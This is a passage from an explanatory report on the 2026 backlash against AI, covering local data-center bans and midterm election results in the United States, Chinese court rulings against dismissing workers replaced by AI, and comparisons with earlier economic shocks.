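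The robot studies are good evidence that people who lose out to machines can change elections without organizing or even agreeing on what has hurt them. But voters exposed to robots helped parties that promised to act against immigration and imports, and the robots remained in use, so the studies are poor evidence that such people get machines restricted. If AI followed that pattern, the backlash would mainly hurt foreigners and trade, and AI companies could go on as before.

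AI may not follow this pattern, because it is easier to blame than a welding robot. A few famous companies make it, their executives say publicly that it will replace workers, and anyone can try it on their own job. The video experiment suggests that this kind of direct evidence increases demand for restrictions more than it increases demand for benefits. The research has not shown that people will act on their demand for restrictions. The petition results are discouraging for anyone hoping to build a movement, but they come from a time when hardly any party had taken a strong position on AI. Anger over trade changed American policy only after a major-party candidate took it up.

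## The American backlash against AI in 2026

Until 2026, Americans who worried about AI had few ways to vote against it, because hardly any candidates had campaigned on the issue. In 2026 they could vote on data centers, the warehouses of computers that train and run AI models. On November 3, voters in dozens of towns chose to restrict or ban data centers, and Democrats, many of whom had campaigned against them, took control of Congress. Electricity bills and water supplies seem to have mattered more in this backlash than lost jobs.

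### How data centers lost their welcome

In early 2025 most Americans were happy for companies to build data centers. Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025* records how quickly that changed:

| Date of survey | Support building data centers across the country | Oppose |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 65% | 14% |
| December 2025 | 45% | 42% |
| April 2026 | 36% | 53% |

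The AI industry moved into the countryside in search of large sites. Five technology companies expected to spend more than $700 billion on American data centers in 2026. *Here's all the ways that data center controversies have transformed the midterm elections* (Levy, 2026) describes how the expansion united conservative ranchers and farmers with left-leaning environmental groups, who all feared for water and farmland. In New Mexico, where Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex near the Mexican border, an environmental group challenged the permits for wells that would supply the complex with millions of gallons of water, saying the state had ignored its own rules on notifying the public. The state was in a drought, and local farmers and ranchers worried about their water rights.

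Residents elsewhere complained about noise and falling property values, but electricity bills were the most common worry. A utility that builds power plants and lines for a new data center may spread the cost over all its customers. In a University of Houston poll, 76 percent of Texas voters expected a new local data center to raise their bills. *Data Center Doldrums* (Lundry 2026) also cites a Consumer Reports survey in which one in five Americans said they had cut back on groceries to pay for electricity. These surveys don't measure how much data centers contributed to rising electricity bills, but people who already struggle to pay may oppose data centers before that is known.

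Tax breaks added to the anger. *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026) reports that Texas exempts data centers from its sales tax, at a projected cost of nearly $3.3 billion. A community organizer in El Paso told Ruddock that rural Texans resented hearing that there was no money for their schools while the state gave billions to data centers. Like John in Rodrik's example, they objected to the terms of the competition as well as to what they had lost.

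The losses from a data center are concentrated, though they are not job losses. People nearby live with the noise and the strain on their wells, while people who use AI live everywhere. But the host town gets tax revenue and construction work. The building trades unions have gained many members, and their national leaders say they have never seen such growth. Union members often come to council meetings to defend projects, which technology executives rarely do.

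Opponents could act quickly because local governments in the United States control land use. In April 2026, voters in Port Washington, Wisconsin, home to a data center project that President Trump supported, voted roughly two to one to restrict future data centers. This was the country's first such referendum (Katzenberger, *Wisconsin city passes nation's first anti-data-center referendum*, 2026). In the same week, voters in Festus, Missouri, removed every incumbent on the city council, largely because the council had approved a $6 billion data center. In Indianapolis, someone fired more than a dozen bullets at the home of a councilman who supported a data center project and left a note reading "No Data Centers". Canary Media's *Data centers are on the ballot in 2026* (2026) reports the Festus vote and the Indianapolis shooting, and notes that the counties around Port Washington and Festus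 vote Republican.

Monterey Park, California, then voted 10,321 to 1,362 to ban data centers, according to Fox Business' *California city votes to permanently ban data centers in first-of-its-kind measure*. By the midterms, more than 500 jurisdictions had approved moratoriums or bans (Arria, 2026, *The GOP Wasn't the Only Midterms Loser*). New York's Democratic governor ordered a one-year ban on large data centers, and Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, promised to end the tax break.

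Towns can block a data center by refusing a building permit, but they can't set tariffs, so furniture workers in the 2000s had no comparable power to stop Chinese imports. This is probably one reason the backlash against those imports took more than fifteen years to change national policy, while opponents of data centers were stopping projects within about a year.

### A separate argument about safety

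In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies began to argue in public about whether to slow AI development. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, published an essay calling for a coordinated slowdown. He proposed that leading developers give outside evaluators "ongoing, employee-like access", with offices, badges and company laptops, so they could monitor safety from inside. He also wanted the governments of the United States and other democracies to help the companies coordinate, and then to seek agreements with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that China's cooperation would be hard to get.

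Huamani (2026), in *Divisions emerge in the tech industry over calls for a coordinated AI slowdown*, describes how the others responded. Sam Altman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, supported "pacing", by which he meant progress that was still rapid but slower than it could have been, because testing and monitoring take time and money. OpenAI also agreed to let evaluators in. Elon Musk, founder of the AI company xAI, wrote that "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind agreed with the direction but thought the details needed work. He had already proposed an industry-funded standards body to test advanced models, similar to the organization that oversees American stockbrokers.

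Mark Zuckerberg of Meta disagreed, saying that liability for harm already gave each company good reason to make its models safe. Jensen Huang, whose company, Nvidia, sells most AI chips, said that market forces were enough and no new laws were needed. Satya Nadella of Microsoft welcomed deliberate pacing but did not want a handful of companies to control it. His objection matters because a slowdown that the leading companies managed among themselves would have no more public consent than the race it replaced.

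Trump refused to support a slowdown, citing competition with China. He had defended data centers for the same reason, and said in August that if he were a mayor or governor he would "absolutely want" one for the jobs and taxes. He conceded that the industry needed "a little public relations help". Altman argued that "no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness".

The executives and the protesters both wanted something to slow down, but for different reasons. Amodei worried that companies might build systems they couldn't control, and his remedy applies to the most capable models wherever their computers are. It would not lower anyone's electricity bill. A rancher worried about his well might be satisfied if the data center recycled its water or moved to another county, but neither change would make its models safer. The two groups could even oppose each other, since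 a company can build more data centers while taking longer to test its models, or train models as fast as possible in places that welcome data centers.

The public sympathized with both arguments. The AP-NORC Center for Public Affairs Research interviewed 2,140 adults on September 24–28, soon after the executives' dispute. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that 64 percent thought AI was developing too quickly in the United States, including 76 percent of Democrats and 54 percent of Republicans. A quarter thought the pace was about right, and 8 percent thought it was too slow. Protecting American workers and keeping AI under human control were each a high priority for the government in the view of about eight in ten adults.

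Members of both parties were also about equally likely to call technological innovation a priority. Respondents could rate every goal as very important, so the ratings don't measure what they would give up. In a poll by the Rainey Center, a Washington think tank, that asked people to choose, 48 percent said the country should put local concerns about electricity and water first even if companies then built more data centers overseas, and 28 percent wanted to make building at home easier. This weakens Trump's argument, because the voters who chose local concerns had already heard that other countries might benefit.

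Neither party had won the public's trust on AI. In the AP-NORC poll, 31 percent of adults approved of how Trump was handling it. When asked which party would do better, 23 percent chose the Democrats, 21 percent chose the Republicans, and 39 percent trusted neither.

### The votes of November 3

Many local results were incomplete on election night, and the first reports understated how badly data centers had done. TPM's *Backlash Against Data Centers Helped Democrats Win the Midterms* (2026) cites the final count by Ballotpedia, an online encyclopedia of American elections, in which voters chose to limit development in 40 of 41 local measures. Lundry's tracker included 47 measures, and the restrictive side won 46. The exception in both counts was Harwood, North Dakota, where about three-quarters of 430 voters rejected a rule requiring an independent review and a public hearing for large industrial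 projects.

Lundry's breakdown suggests that voters were surest when they could picture what they were voting on:

| Type of measure | Number | Average vote for the restrictive side |
|---|---|---|
| Advisory vote on whether to allow data centers | 10 | 81% |
| Vote on a specific project | 6 | 79% |
| Ban on data centers of any size | 4 | 78% |
| Moratorium or pause | 7 | 74% |
| Ban above a certain size or power use | 14 | 71% |
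| General planning rule that doesn't mention data centers | 5 | 51% |

The remaining measure, in Perry, Ohio, passed with 87 percent of the vote. It required any very large data center to post a bond before receiving a tax break.

In some of the votes, residents also expressed anger at local officials. In February, the council of Wilmington, Ohio, rezoned about 546 acres of rural land for data centers, and residents collected enough signatures to put the decision on the ballot. The developer's deal reportedly collapsed over the summer, but about 80 percent of voters still voted to overturn the rezoning.

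The measures drew only about 260,000 votes, often in places where opponents had already organized, so they are not a representative sample of the country. But exit polls by NBC and CBS both found that 76 percent of voters nationally opposed having a data center in their community. In the CBS poll, that included 87 percent of Democrats, 78 percent of independents and 62 percent of Republicans. Voters object less to data centers farther away. In a Stockton University poll, New Jersey voters split evenly on data centers in general, 40 to 40 percent, but 52 percent opposed them in New Jersey and 65 percent in their own town.

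Democrats won several of the states where companies were building most:

| State | Winner | Position on data centers |
|---|---|---|
| Texas | Gina Hinojosa, governor | Halt new construction until the state passes rules on water, electricity, air and property rights |
| Texas | James Talarico, senator | End the sales tax exemption |
| Ohio | Amy Acton, governor | Moratorium on new construction |
| Ohio | Sherrod Brown, senator | Ran ads calling his opponent "the face of data centers in Ohio" |
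| Georgia | Keisha Lance Bottoms, governor | Pause construction across the state |

*Blue Tsunami's Clearest Takeaway* (Mansoor, 2026) reports that all three new governors had promised moratoriums. Georgia's Democrats also took control of the Public Service Commission, which regulates the state's utilities, for the first time since 1996. ABC News' *Data centers took a beating in the midterm elections* (2026) reports that 32 of the 34 winning candidates for governor nationwide supported stronger regulation of data centers, and 12 supported bans or moratoriums. Some changed their minds during the campaign. David Crowley, the Democrat who won in Wisconsin, opposed a moratorium at first but came to support one under pressure from his Republican opponent.

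The AI industry had spent heavily to prevent such results. Leading the Future, a super PAC (a committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums independently of candidates), took money from the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, among others. It and its affiliates spent millions of dollars on races from South Carolina to Arizona. Chow (2026) concludes in *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* that pro-AI groups struggled to turn their spending into victories. Democratic groups ran ads against Republican members of Congress who had voted in 2025 to override state AI laws, and Democrats unseated Republicans in districts in Ohio, Wisconsin, Arizona and Pennsylvania where those ads ran. We don't know how these races would have gone without the ads, and Democrats were winning nearly everywhere that year, so almost any money spent against them would look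 wasted.

### How much the winners could delay

Texas is due to add 41 percent of new American data center capacity in 2028, according to the research firm SemiAnalysis. Ohio, Georgia and Arizona come next, and Democrats won all three. Curi (2026), in *Voters deliver "AI earthquake," rebuking tech and billionaires*, reports that nearly two-thirds of 2028 capacity could face delays. That figure assumes the winners act on their promises, so it is closer to an upper limit than a forecast. Most of the data centers due in 2027 are already under construction.

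Curi reports that a halt of more than six months in Texas would bring extended delays there. The halt would last about six months if Hinojosa stops new construction when she takes office in January and lets it resume when the legislative session ends in mid-2027. Democrats did not win full control of the Texas state government, so she will need some Republican votes for the rules she wants or for a longer halt. She may get them, since Abbott was already promising tougher rules. Most political analysts don't expect Democrats to block construction permanently.

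OpenAI responded on November 5 with a set of commitments to the communities where it builds, and asked lawmakers for "clear rules for how the industry builds". The Nasdaq, a technology-heavy stock index, fell the same day. Dan Diorio of the Data Center Coalition, an industry group, said he expected the winners to try to enact the moratoriums they had promised, and warned that host communities would lose tax revenue. Crowley said he was discussing proposals that would require developers to disclose their water and energy use, show community support for a project, and protect other customers from the cost of its power.

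Such rules are a form of compensation, and opponents may accept them. Two-thirds of voters in the Rainey Center poll wanted developers to sign agreements on community benefits before building. When the pollsters told people that modern data centers recycle their water, net support rose by 31 points. The effect would probably be smaller in a real campaign, where people would also hear the other side, but the result suggests that much of the opposition depends on how companies build. Voters may still want an enforceable promise, since 61 percent wanted Congress to turn the industry's voluntary pledge into law and only 15 percent thought the pledge was enough.

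### What moved the voters

In NBC's exit poll, 56 percent of voters said AI and data centers were a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress. Larger shares said the same about government corruption (90 percent), the cost of living (89 percent), the war in Iran (74 percent) and immigration enforcement (73 percent).

Even that figure is probably too high, because people tend to give some weight to any issue a pollster mentions. TrueDot.ai tested this in a survey of 1,952 registered voters, which OpenAI paid for, by splitting the sample at random. It asked half of them how much candidates' positions on data centers had influenced their vote, and 57 percent said "a lot" or "some". It first asked the other half whether those positions had influenced their vote at all, and only 33 percent said yes. In the whole sample, 3 percent named data centers as the most important issue. OpenAI had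 an interest in a low number, but only about a quarter of voters in the AP's voter survey called the issue crucial, and NBC's pre-election poll found the same 3 percent.

A small group can still decide a close race. Brown won his Senate seat in Ohio by about five points. If data centers had led 3 percent of voters to switch from his opponent to him, the margin would have moved six points, enough to account for his victory. But many of the people who cared most about data centers would have voted for a Democrat anyway. CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* (2026) reports that most Republicans opposed a data center in their area and still voted Republican.

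Much of the Democrats' success was the usual swing against an unpopular president's party. Reason's *It was a data center election after all* (2026) argues that data centers mattered, but concedes that Trump and his party were unpopular on almost every issue and that Democrats who featured data centers in their ads tended to do worse than those who didn't. It attributes the weaker results to Republicans having also turned against data centers, so the issue no longer set Democrats apart. Candidates in harder races may also have been more likely to run such ads. NJTODAY.NEWS's *Climate group says exit poll shows Democrats gained edge on data center issue* (2026) reports a poll for the campaign group Climate Power that gave Democrats a 21-point advantage on the issue among battleground voters, but an advantage on one issue may not win many votes if voters care more about others.

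The cost of living was the strongest motive for opposing data centers. When TrueDot asked what worried people about them, 23 percent chose higher electricity bills, 15 percent harms from AI, 15 percent strain on the power grid and 13 percent water use. Lundry argues that voters treated data centers as the one pressure on their budgets that they could vote against. This would explain why local measures produced landslides against data centers while the issue played a modest role in the congressional vote.

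The evidence that people voted out of fear for their jobs is weak. About eight in ten wanted the government to protect workers from AI, but that doesn't show that the issue decided their votes. The figures on what moved votes don't separate job fears from other "harms from AI," which could include anything from unemployment to extinction. In a Change Research test, mentioning AI raised opposition to data centers only slightly. Nationally, 55 percent opposed them when the question said that they power AI, and 51 percent when it described them only as storing and processing data. Some people in the second group would have thought of AI anyway, so the test may understate how much AI affects opposition. When residents did raise jobs, they often doubted that data centers would create many, according to Brookings' *Why data centers are a top issue in the 2026 midterms* (2026).

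Fear of uncontrolled AI was widespread but seems to have moved few votes by itself. Some politicians combined it with anger at tech leaders. Jon Ossoff, re-elected as a senator from Georgia, said in his victory speech that the "titans of Silicon Valley" were digging bunkers for themselves while warning that their technology risked human extinction. Several candidates who favored stricter AI safety rules also won seats in Congress, though they were running in a very good year for Democrats.

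Ossoff was appealing to distrust of the rich and powerful as much as to fear of the technology, and the surveys show the distrust more clearly. In the TrueDot poll, 28 percent said that "politicians aren't listening" had affected their vote, more than the 23 percent who cited data centers. Voters in Wilmington and Festus punished councils that had approved projects over residents' objections. The wind turbine experiments suggest that consultation might have prevented some of this anger, though probably not among people who would have opposed a data center next door however the decision was made.

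The politics of 2026 gives only limited support to the argument that AI lost public consent because of job losses, because voters restricted data centers before AI had displaced many workers, and mainly for other reasons. It also shows that Americans are willing to restrict AI companies directly, which voters exposed to robots never did to robot makers. If large layoffs come, the people who lose their jobs will already have local groups, ballot measures and sympathetic governors to turn to.

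### The vote on a billionaire tax

On the same day, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a 5 percent tax on the wealth of people and trusts with more than $1 billion. Early returns showed it heading for defeat. In Alhambra, a city of 80,000 near Los Angeles, about 83 percent voted to lock in a ban on data centers.

The two results suggest that voters who resent technology billionaires would rather restrict what they build than tax their wealth. This fits the experiment that showed workers videos of AI doing their jobs, but the results are a poor test of the idea, because Alhambra is a tiny part of California and its residents may also have voted for the tax. Precinct results could settle whether they did, much as polling-station results let researchers study New Zealand's vote on its electoral system.

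The campaigns were also very different. Technology leaders financed a large effort against the tax, and prominent Democrats, including Governor Gavin Newsom, opposed it. Someone who wanted billionaires to pay more could have voted no because they disliked the tax's design or feared that the state would lose income tax if rich people left. A town that bans a data center usually gives up only potential tax revenue. The proposition also did not offer to compensate workers displaced by AI, so its apparent defeat is weak evidence about how people would vote on such an offer.

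## China's limits on replacing workers with AI

Chinese workers can't vote out a government that lets AI take their jobs, or ban a data center by referendum, but their government still acts as if it could lose their consent. By late 2026 courts in several Chinese cities had ruled that an employer could not dismiss people simply because AI now did their work, which most American employers are free to do. But the government was also pressing companies to adopt AI quickly. The State Council's *Deepening the Implementation of the “Artificial Intelligence+” Initiative* (2025), a cabinet policy usually known as AI Plus, encourages the use of AI in almost every industry and aims for 70 percent adoption across key sectors by 2027 and 90 percent by 2030.

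### Why the Communist Party fears unemployment

*The Political Limits of China's AI Diffusion Ambitions* (Scanlon, 2026) describes a tacit bargain in which Chinese people accept one-party rule in exchange for rising living standards. Political scientists call this performance legitimacy. Unlike an elected government, the Communist Party can't point to its election when the economy does badly, so high unemployment weakens its claim to rule as well as its popularity. The State Council's five-year employment plan of June 2026, *实施就业优先战略“十五五”规划*, ties jobs to the country's lasting stability and treats preventing large-scale unemployment as the minimum the government must achieve.

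The Party has imposed mass layoffs before. State-owned firms laid off 25 million workers between 1998 and 2001, according to Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs*. That is about ten times as many as lost their jobs in East Germany, though China's workforce was also far larger. Many had expected to keep their jobs, housing and pensions for life. In the spring of 2002, tens of thousands of laid-off workers in Daqing and Liaoyang, industrial cities in the northeast, protested over severance terms, unpaid wages and corrupt managers. The authorities jailed two of the Liaoyang leaders. They also expanded the *dibao*, a means-tested minimum income payment, from fewer than 3 million urban recipients in 1999 to more than 20 million in 2002. Repression and small payments kept the protests local, and the Party stayed in power without reversing the reform.

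Sheehan, a researcher at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, thinks this history explains why Chinese leaders were slow to worry about AI. Output per person grew 25-fold between 1980 and 2020, so officials learned that growth would eventually provide for most people who lost their jobs. Growth did much less for older workers in the northeast, which has still not fully recovered.

Chinese officials are less confident now. Sheehan asked about a dozen people who advise on Chinese AI policy to rank seven risks from AI over the coming decade. They ranked job losses sixth in early 2024 and second in early 2026, almost level with misinformation. He calls the survey very unscientific, but the change matches what he sees in official documents. The economy has also been weak since the pandemic. Unemployment among people aged 16 to 24 who are not students reached 18.9 percent in August 2025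 and was still 16.9 percent in March 2026. AI is probably responsible for only part of that, since private firms were hiring little and the property market had slumped.

### The Wuhan robotaxis

Sheehan traces much of the change in officials' thinking to Wuhan, where the technology company Baidu was expanding its driverless taxi service in 2024. In late June a local taxi company published a letter complaining about falling incomes. Most of it was about ride-hailing apps, which had been taking customers for years, but the part that spread online accused technology companies of using robotaxis to snatch drivers' "rice bowls", meaning their livelihoods. About two weeks later a Baidu robotaxi hit a jaywalking pedestrian, who was not badly hurt. People online disagreed about who was at fault, but the argument about rice bowls became one of the most popular topics on Chinese social media.

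Sheehan also heard that drivers had organized a kind of strike, repeatedly ordering robotaxis and canceling at the last minute until the service stopped working. He found no record of it. It may have been a rumor, or censors may have removed the evidence, though he thinks such thorough censorship would be unusual.

Several influential people in Chinese AI policy separately told Sheehan that Wuhan had made officials take both job losses and the fear of them seriously. He finds this reaction out of proportion to a short-lived online argument. That is partly why he gives the strike story some credence, since the Party pays close attention to collective action. According to Scanlon, the authorities also stopped approving new Baidu robotaxis and the company's expansion into other cities for several months in the second half of 2024. The pause may have been partly a response to the accident as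 well as to the drivers.

The Wuhan drivers could draw attention to their complaint more easily than most people who lose work to AI, because they worked in one city, had a company to speak for them and could point to the vehicles taking their fares. Their complaint affected policy within months, faster than the complaints of American furniture workers did, even though those workers could vote.

### How the courts decide AI dismissals

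The first widely publicized ruling came from Beijing. A man named Liu had collected map data by hand for the same company since 2009. In 2024 the company switched to automated collection using AI, closed his department and dismissed him. It relied on Article 40 of the Labor Contract Law, which lets an employer end a contract if three things are true:

1. The objective circumstances on which the contract was based have changed in a major way.
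2. The change has made the contract impossible to carry out.
3. The employer has consulted the worker about changing the contract, and they couldn't agree.

The case therefore depended on whether adopting AI counts as such a change. The arbitration panel decided that the change must be one the employer could neither foresee nor control, such as a natural disaster or a new law that forces a factory to move. Liu's company had chosen to adopt AI to compete, so the panel ruled that the consequences were an ordinary business risk, which the company could not pass on to him. Two courts upheld the decision, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026), and in December 2025 Beijing's labor bureau published it as a model for similar disputes.

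The best-known case is from Hangzhou, a center of the AI industry. According to the Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026), a worker named Zhou joined a technology company in 2022 to check the answers of AI models. Once the models could do the checking themselves, the company offered him a lower post at 15,000 yuan a month instead of 25,000. When he refused, it dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation, which he considered too little. The court found that the company had not shown that his contract was impossible to carry out. It also found that a 40 percent pay cut was not a reasonable offer.

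Two later reports show that much depends on the employer's conduct. *公司以“AI替岗”裁员违法吗？* (2026), in the newspaper Workers' Daily, covers a graphic designer in Guangzhou, and *借口岗位被智能系统替代辞退员工* (2026), on the news site Shuimu, covers a cashier in Yantai.

| City | Job | How the employer handled it | Award |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beijing | Map data collector | Could not show that it had consulted him | 791,815 yuan |
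| Hangzhou | Quality supervisor for AI models | Offered a post with a 40% pay cut | More than 260,000 yuan |
| Guangzhou | Graphic designer | Could not prove that it had offered another design post | About 35,000 yuan, on top of severance |
| Yantai | Cashier | Judged the worker unfit for other posts before any consultation | 78,000 yuan, on top of severance |

These rulings do not ban companies from replacing people with AI. Chen Shiyuan, a judge in the Guangzhou case, said that courts must ask in each case whether AI has replaced a job in a way the employer could not resist, foresee or reasonably control. An employer might pass that test if AI made a whole occupation obsolete, but as this happens more often, it will become harder to claim it was unforeseeable.

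Article 41 of the same law also allows collective layoffs after a "major technological innovation". A company that wants to cut at least 20 people, or a tenth of its staff, must explain its plans to the union or the workers 30 days in advance and report them to the labor authorities. In *你的岗位会被人工智能替代吗？*, Zhou Qian (2026) quotes the Beijing lawyer Yu Yue, who says companies rarely use this route for AI because the standards are unclear and the procedure is demanding. Shen Jianfeng, a law professor also interviewed for the article, thinks AI replacement belongs under Article 41. If courts agree with him and clarify the standards, large layoffs could become easier to justify than dismissing one worker.

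### What it costs to break the rules

A worker lawfully dismissed under Article 40 gets roughly one month's pay for each year of service, and a worker dismissed unlawfully is owed twice that. For someone who has worked for nine years at 10,000 yuan a month, lawful severance is 90,000 yuan and unlawful dismissal costs 180,000, so breaking the law costs the employer an extra 90,000. If only one in three such workers brings a claim and wins, the average extra cost is 30,000 yuan, which a company whose software does the work cheaply would recover in little more than three months. The law also lets workers ask for their jobs back, but all four of these workers sought money. In practice, the rulings add only a small cost to replacing workers.

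Stephen G. reports in *China on AI Job Loss* that many people on Zhihu, a Chinese question-and-answer site, made a similar point about the Beijing case. They argued that a company risks little by refusing to pay, because most workers avoid arbitration, which is tedious and leaves a record that could put off future employers. Firms can also get around the rules by using short-term contracts or agency workers, or by not replacing people who leave. Local officials have reason to tolerate this because they are responsible for both economic growth and enforcing labor law, a conflict the sociologist Ching Kwan Lee described in her study of Chinese labor protests.

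Some workers do use the law. Hangzhou's courts handled 12,359 labor disputes in 2025, 62 percent more than the year before, according to Sixth Tone's *AI Took His Job. A Chinese Court Awarded Him $38,000*. Only some of these involved AI. *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026), a New York Times article reprinted in Malaysia's The Star, quotes Zhou's lawyer, Jiang Xiaotong, who thinks people have become much more willing to take legal action since Zhou's case became a model. More claims would raise the average penalty, and so the cost of replacing people.

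The rulings can't help people without an employment contract, such as graduates whom nobody hires and self-employed drivers whose passengers switch to robotaxis. More than 200 million Chinese people do gig work, such as driving and delivering food. The rulings would also do little to protect the occupation behind the Wuhan complaint that first worried officials.

Reported layoffs suggest that the protections have not stopped companies from cutting jobs. Chan and Fu (2026), in *Workers in China worry over being replaced*, interviewed Fei Zhaojun, a Beijing programmer whose boss asked him whether AI could soon replace people in coding jobs. Two weeks later the company laid him off along with about 160 colleagues. In August 2026, eight months after the Beijing labor bureau published its model case, Chan and Fu described such layoffs as increasingly common. Large Chinese technology firms have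 cut or restructured tens of thousands of jobs, partly because of AI. Many layoffs are lawful, since the law lets a company and its workers agree to end a contract, and companies may have laid off even more people without the rulings. There is also little sign that the rules have slowed AI adoption. The share of industrial companies that said they used AI models and agents rose from 9.6 percent in 2024 to 47.5 percent in 2025, according to the research firm IDC, though most of that increase came before the rulings became widely known.

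### The guidelines of October 2026

In January 2026 the labor ministry promised a policy on AI and jobs. The State Council published it on October 23, with 18 tasks in six areas. Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026) reports that the government wants companies to introduce AI first where workers are scarce or the work is dangerous. In labor-intensive industries, officials are to carefully manage the "scope, pace, and intensity" of its use. People who lose their jobs should get retraining, help finding work and their full unemployment insurance on time.

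The government encourages much of this without requiring it. For example, it asks companies that introduce AI on a large scale to warn affected workers in advance. It also wants a system for assessing the risk to jobs before companies adopt AI, and a national standard already gives guidance on how to do this for generative AI. The standard was voluntary when Sheehan described it in early 2026. He notes that China often begins with vague rules and tightens them over several years, as it did with labels for AI-generated content, so these assessments may eventually become compulsory.

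Some Chinese officials and business leaders have proposed stronger measures. Lü Guoquan of the national trade union federation suggested that China could learn from foreign practices such as barring companies from replacing more than 30 percent of the workers in any one position, or charging an extra tax of 0.5 to 3 percent to fund unemployment benefits. Liu Qingfeng, founder of the AI company iFlytek, called for special insurance against losing work to AI and a grace period of 6 to 12 months before layoffs.

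### Slowing down or buying consent

Scanlon reads these policies as a sign that China may adopt AI more slowly than Washington assumes, because the Party fears unrest. The Wuhan freeze is her best evidence. An industry representative also told her that Meituan, China's largest food delivery company, had limited its use of driverless delivery vehicles because the government wanted to protect its couriers. That is one person's account, but it fits the October guidelines' caution about labor-intensive industries. If she is right, American politicians who cite competition with China as a reason not to slow down are overestimating how freely China can adopt AI.

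The same policies could also be a way to keep accelerating AI. A government that wants AI everywhere by 2030 has to prevent the kind of anger that stopped data centers in the United States, and reassuring rulings are an easy way to do that. The October guidelines also fit this reading, because they tell officials to pursue AI Plus further and treat it as a source of new jobs. None of the rulings or guidelines limits how capable a model a Chinese company may build.

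The second reading fits most of the economy better, since adoption has risen quickly and the government has kept its targets. The first fits occupations such as driving and delivery, where many people would lose the same kind of work at once and could protest together. Sheehan combines the two, guessing that the authorities see restrictions on layoffs as temporary friction that gives people more time to adjust.

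It is hard to tell whether Chinese workers consent to AI. Shujing He, an analyst in Beijing, told Chan and Fu that there seemed to be far less hostility to AI in China than elsewhere. But people may also rush to use AI because they fear falling behind. When OpenClaw, an AI agent, became a craze in early 2026, the writer Poe Zhao, whom Sheehan quotes, called the enthusiasm "closer to grassroots career panic". Censorship also hides some opposition, and workers who saw what happened to the leaders in Liaoyang have reason to keep quiet.

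Buying consent would also become much more expensive if layoffs sped up. So far employers have paid most of the cost, through severance and court awards. Xi Jinping, China's leader, has warned against "welfarism", which he thinks makes people lazy, and many local governments are too deep in debt to pay their staff on time. Between 2016 and 2020 the central government set aside 100 billion yuan for about 1.3 million displaced coal workers, about 77,000 yuan each, and expected local governments to contribute similar sums. Support on that scale prevented unrest in at least one mining city, Wuhai, where Stephen G. found no reports of petitions. If AI displaced 25 million people, as many as state firms laid off around 2000, the central government's share at the same rate would be about 1.9 trillion yuan. China's core AI industry was worth about 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, according to Xinhua's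 *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

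## How far the earlier cases resemble AI

The first table shows how each change came about, and the second shows how people responded. The last row of each table covers the American reaction to AI up to late 2026.

| Case | Who set the pace | What voters heard beforehand | How fast the losses came | Where they fell |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand, from 1984 | Finance ministers of both main parties | Little, and both parties broke promises | Unemployment rose from 3.6% to 11% in six years | Forestry, mining and factory workers, many of them Māori |
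| Poland, from 1990 | Solidarity's finance minister | A promise to index wages | Unemployment reached 16.4% in four years | Workers in state firms |
| East Germany, from 1990 | The Bonn government and the Treuhand | A promise of prosperity, which won the election | About a third of workers lost their jobs within five years | One region |
| Russia, from 1992 | The president and a small team | A warning of six bad months | Real wages fell by a third in a year | Most workers and savers |
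| Chinese state firms, from 1998 | The Communist Party | No vote | 25 million layoffs in four years | Older industrial cities, especially in the northeast |
| Chinese imports to the US, from 2001 | Congress and presidents of both parties | That the US would give up almost nothing | About a decade | Factory towns |
| Industrial robots | Manufacturers | No vote | Decades | Factory workers without degrees |
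| AI in the US | AI companies and employers | No vote | Few measured losses so far | People aged 22 to 25 in exposed jobs |

| Case | Compensation | Whom people blamed | Time until the reaction | What it changed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New Zealand | Little, and benefits fell in 1991 | Both main parties | 6 years to Labour's defeat, 9 to the referendum | The electoral system |
| Poland | Early retirement and disability pensions | Solidarity's governments | Under 4 years | The government |
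| East Germany | 1.5 to 2 trillion euros over 25 years | The Treuhand and West Germans, later immigrants | Months for protests, decades for the AfD | How easterners vote |
| Russia | Vouchers, and cheap shares for insiders | The old system, then the reformers | Under 2 years | Who sat in parliament |
| Chinese state firms | Severance and a small minimum income | Managers | About 4 years | Welfare payments |
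| Chinese imports to the US | Very little | China and the politicians who signed trade deals | 16 years to the first large tariffs | Trade policy |
| Industrial robots | Ordinary welfare benefits | Immigrants and imports | Decades | Support for the radical right |
| AI in the US | None specific to AI | Data centers, technology leaders and local officials | About a year | Local building rules |

Voters usually punished the people behind a change but kept the change. American tariffs and data center bans are the exceptions, perhaps because both were easy to impose. A president can raise a tariff and a town can refuse a permit, but Polish voters could not realistically have brought back the planned economy. By the same reasoning, it is much easier to stop an unbuilt data center than to remove software that every office already uses.

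The speed of people's losses does not reliably predict how quickly they react. Having somewhere to take a grievance seems to matter more. Russians lost more in a year than American factory towns lost in ten, yet a majority still backed the policy in the 1993 referendum. Opponents of data centers won local bans far sooner than American factory workers won tariffs, though their losses were much smaller.

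East Germany had the clearest mandate and by far the most money, yet resentment has lasted longest there. This counts against the idea that a mandate or generous compensation secures consent. But eight cases can't separate the effects of eight factors, so these patterns are better for generating hypotheses than for predicting AI's effects.

### The case that AI is not another China shock

The most detailed argument against the comparison is *AI versus the China Shock*, published in June 2026 by the Economic Innovation Group, a Washington think tank. The paper first identifies the workers most exposed to each shock. For Chinese imports, these were workers in industries such as footwear and toys, where import growth between 1991 and 2007 came to at least 15 percent of the industry's output. These industries employed about 6 million people, or 5 percent of the workforce, while 82 percent of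 workers had no exposure.

For AI, they used estimates of which tasks it could help people finish in half the time or less. About 27 percent of Americans work in occupations where at least half the tasks meet that test, but fewer than 1 percent work in occupations where 90 percent of them do. The think tank's conclusions hold wherever it draws the line. The table uses the broad definition:

| | Most exposed to Chinese imports | Exposed to AI |
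|---|---|---|
| High school education or less | More than half | 17% |
| Advanced degree | 6% | 18% |
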